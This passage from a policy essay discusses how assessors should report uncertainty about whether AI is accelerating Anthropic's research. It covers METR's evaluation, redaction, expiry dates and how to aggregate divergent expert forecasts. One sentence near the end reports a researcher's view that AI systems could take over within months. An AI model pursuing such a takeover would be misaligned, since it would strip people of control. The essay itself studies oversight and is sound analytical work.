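The policy also uses one threshold for several measures with very different costs. They include keeping logs of all critical AI development and paying for ambitious "moonshot" research on security. With Hill's rule, each measure could have its own test. Suppose logging alone prevented the whole loss of 100 and cost 5. It would be worth its cost under every prior in the high-confidence set, because even the lowest gives an expected loss of 10. A measure that cost 30 would be worth its cost under every prior only at medium confidence. The government could therefore require the logs before deciding on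 the other measures.

Anthropic defines the threshold, judges whether it has met that threshold, and decides what follows. The fourth requirement is meant to separate these tasks. An outside evaluator can check the judgement, as METR did, but this does not give it a say in how cautious the policy should be. Anthropic accepts that an individual developer is badly placed to settle these questions, and suggests that third parties should ideally determine which arguments for safety are adequate.

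A yes-or-no threshold can hide how close an estimate is to it, as happened in August. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A probability would have been better still. For example, a hypothetical 40% chance that the factor had passed two is consistent with a best estimate just below two, and would give a government reason to prepare.

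Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July. By November, Cotra concluded from the published evidence that it had. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

### A precise probability instead

Many forecasters would not report ranges at all. As *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* recommends, they would give an exact probability and how far they expect it to move. For the specimen, assessors might write that the chance is 60%, and that they expect another six months of research to move it to either 45% or 75%, with equal probability. (All the numbers here are invented too.)

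The second part of such a statement can change a decision. At 60%, the expected loss without safeguards is 60, so a Bayesian government would pay the 30 for them. It would gain nothing by waiting for the research, because it would also pay at 45% or 75%.

Now suppose that the research would move the estimate to either 20% or 80%. For the average to stay at 60%, the higher figure must have a probability of two-thirds. A government that waits would pay 30 if the estimate rises, and accept an expected loss of 20 if it falls. Its expected cost is

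2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 20 ≈ 26.7

This is 3.3 less than the cost of safeguards now, so the government should wait if the research costs less than 3.3 and the loss can't happen in the meantime. The second condition is doubtful for AI, because six months of faster progress may be exactly what the safeguards are meant to protect against.

Forecasters can also say how much they would expect their estimate to change if they had someone else's knowledge. An outsider might say 60%, and add that an evaluator who had seen all of Anthropic's data could reasonably give any probability between 30% and 85%. This range helps account for secret evidence and is easier to interpret than "medium confidence".

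The best argument for the forecasters' approach seems to be that exact probabilities are easier to check. Of a hundred outcomes that a forecaster puts at 60%, about sixty should occur, but almost nothing could show that a range of 10–95% was wrong. If an assessment body asked similar questions every few months about several developers, it could build up a record, and governments would learn how far to trust it.

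If a panel's members give answers from 20% to 90%, it can publish a median of 60%, but few of them may believe that number. This problem led to the use of sets of priors. A government that wants safeguards to be worth their cost on every view it takes seriously needs to know the other answers too.

The two approaches disagree about how to decide, but the same report could inform both. The exact figure can be the smallest of the nested sets, so the finding becomes 60% with low confidence, 40–80% with medium confidence and 10–95% with high confidence. A Bayesian would use the 60% whatever the stakes, and a more cautious government would use one of the ranges.

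### Obstacles that better reporting could reduce

The most obvious obstacle is secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. METR kept control of its conclusions, marked where redactions mattered, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says readers must still rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

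Assessors could reduce this problem by giving one range based on all the evidence and another based only on the public evidence. Suppose that, at medium confidence, the full evidence supported a range of 40–80% and the public evidence a range of 20–85%. If safeguards cost 30, the unanimity rule would favour them under the first range and leave the choice open under the second. A government could then see that its decision depended on how far it trusted the evaluators, and might use its legal powers to examine the non-public evidence itself.

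Better reporting would not remove the reason for secrecy. If the redacted details would help competitors, publishing them could cause the acceleration that the assessment is meant to warn of. Better reporting would also not give evaluators more access. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try out the unreleased models.

A traceable account of the evidence would also make weak support easier to spot. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, it found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought that one part of the case, a survey of how staff used the models, provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic also relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of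 acceleration. If each source had a separate entry, a reader could set the survey aside and judge what the remaining evidence supports.

Findings about AI also go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces how estimates of Anthropic's own speed-up changed during autumn 2026. Anthropic's figure in late September was 1.5 times or more. A later estimate was about 1.7, which METR's analysis raised to about 1.9 by adding recent unreleased models. Readers who saw only the public models could not have worked out that last increase.

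Assessors can give each finding an expiry date and name the events that would make them revise it sooner, such as a new generation of models. A ministry would then know not to base a ten-year plan on a range that was valid for three months.

### Obstacles that need better evidence

An expiry date warns readers that a finding may be out of date, but someone still has to produce the next one. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, during which the quantity it was measuring may have changed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The ratings could therefore fall over time even if researchers work harder, whereas decades of study slowly raised the ratings for climate sensitivity.

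The evidence also has few independent sources. Estimates of climate sensitivity combine several lines of evidence, and an error in one need not affect the others. Almost everything known about the pace at Anthropic comes from Anthropic, including the index scores, the training data and the interviews, and it covers about a year. Brinsa mentions that a slow period before late 2025 might make the later increase look larger than it was, and further analysis of the same scores could not rule this out. Google DeepMind's figures don't help much, because they describe a different company.

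A developer could get better evidence of AI's contribution by, for example, choosing some teams at random to work for a few months without its newest models and comparing their results with those of other teams. This could cause the company to lose ground to competitors, and it would show the effect on teams rather than on the whole company. But it would be the first evidence of AI's contribution that did not rest on comparing one period with another.

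The last obstacle is that experts disagree about the overall picture. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR published its assessment, many people revised their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that another safety researcher, Paul Christiano, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

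Such people disagree about several connected questions, so reporting a separate range for each question can misrepresent their views. One expert might be 90% sure that the pace will double, because she thinks it nearly has already, and for the same reason put the chance of serious harm from a doubling at only 10%. Another might think that a doubling would require a real break with the past. He gives it a 40% probability, and puts the chance of serious harm at 50% if it happens.

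| | Pace doubles | Harm if it doubles | Doubling and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second expert | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Separate ranges | 40–90% | 10–50% | 4–45% |

If safeguards cost 30 and the loss is 100, a government that multiplies the separate ranges gets a worst-case expected loss of 45, so it buys them under the maxmin rule. But neither expert thinks the expected loss is above 20. The 45 combines the first expert's view of the pace with the second expert's view of the danger. Nested sets can avoid this mistake because each prior covers all the questions together, but only if assessors report each expert's answers as a group.

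Assessors would still have to decide which experts' views belong in the medium-confidence set. If the evidence so far fits two experts' views equally well, there is no good reason to leave either out, and the set will stay wide until one expert's prediction fails.
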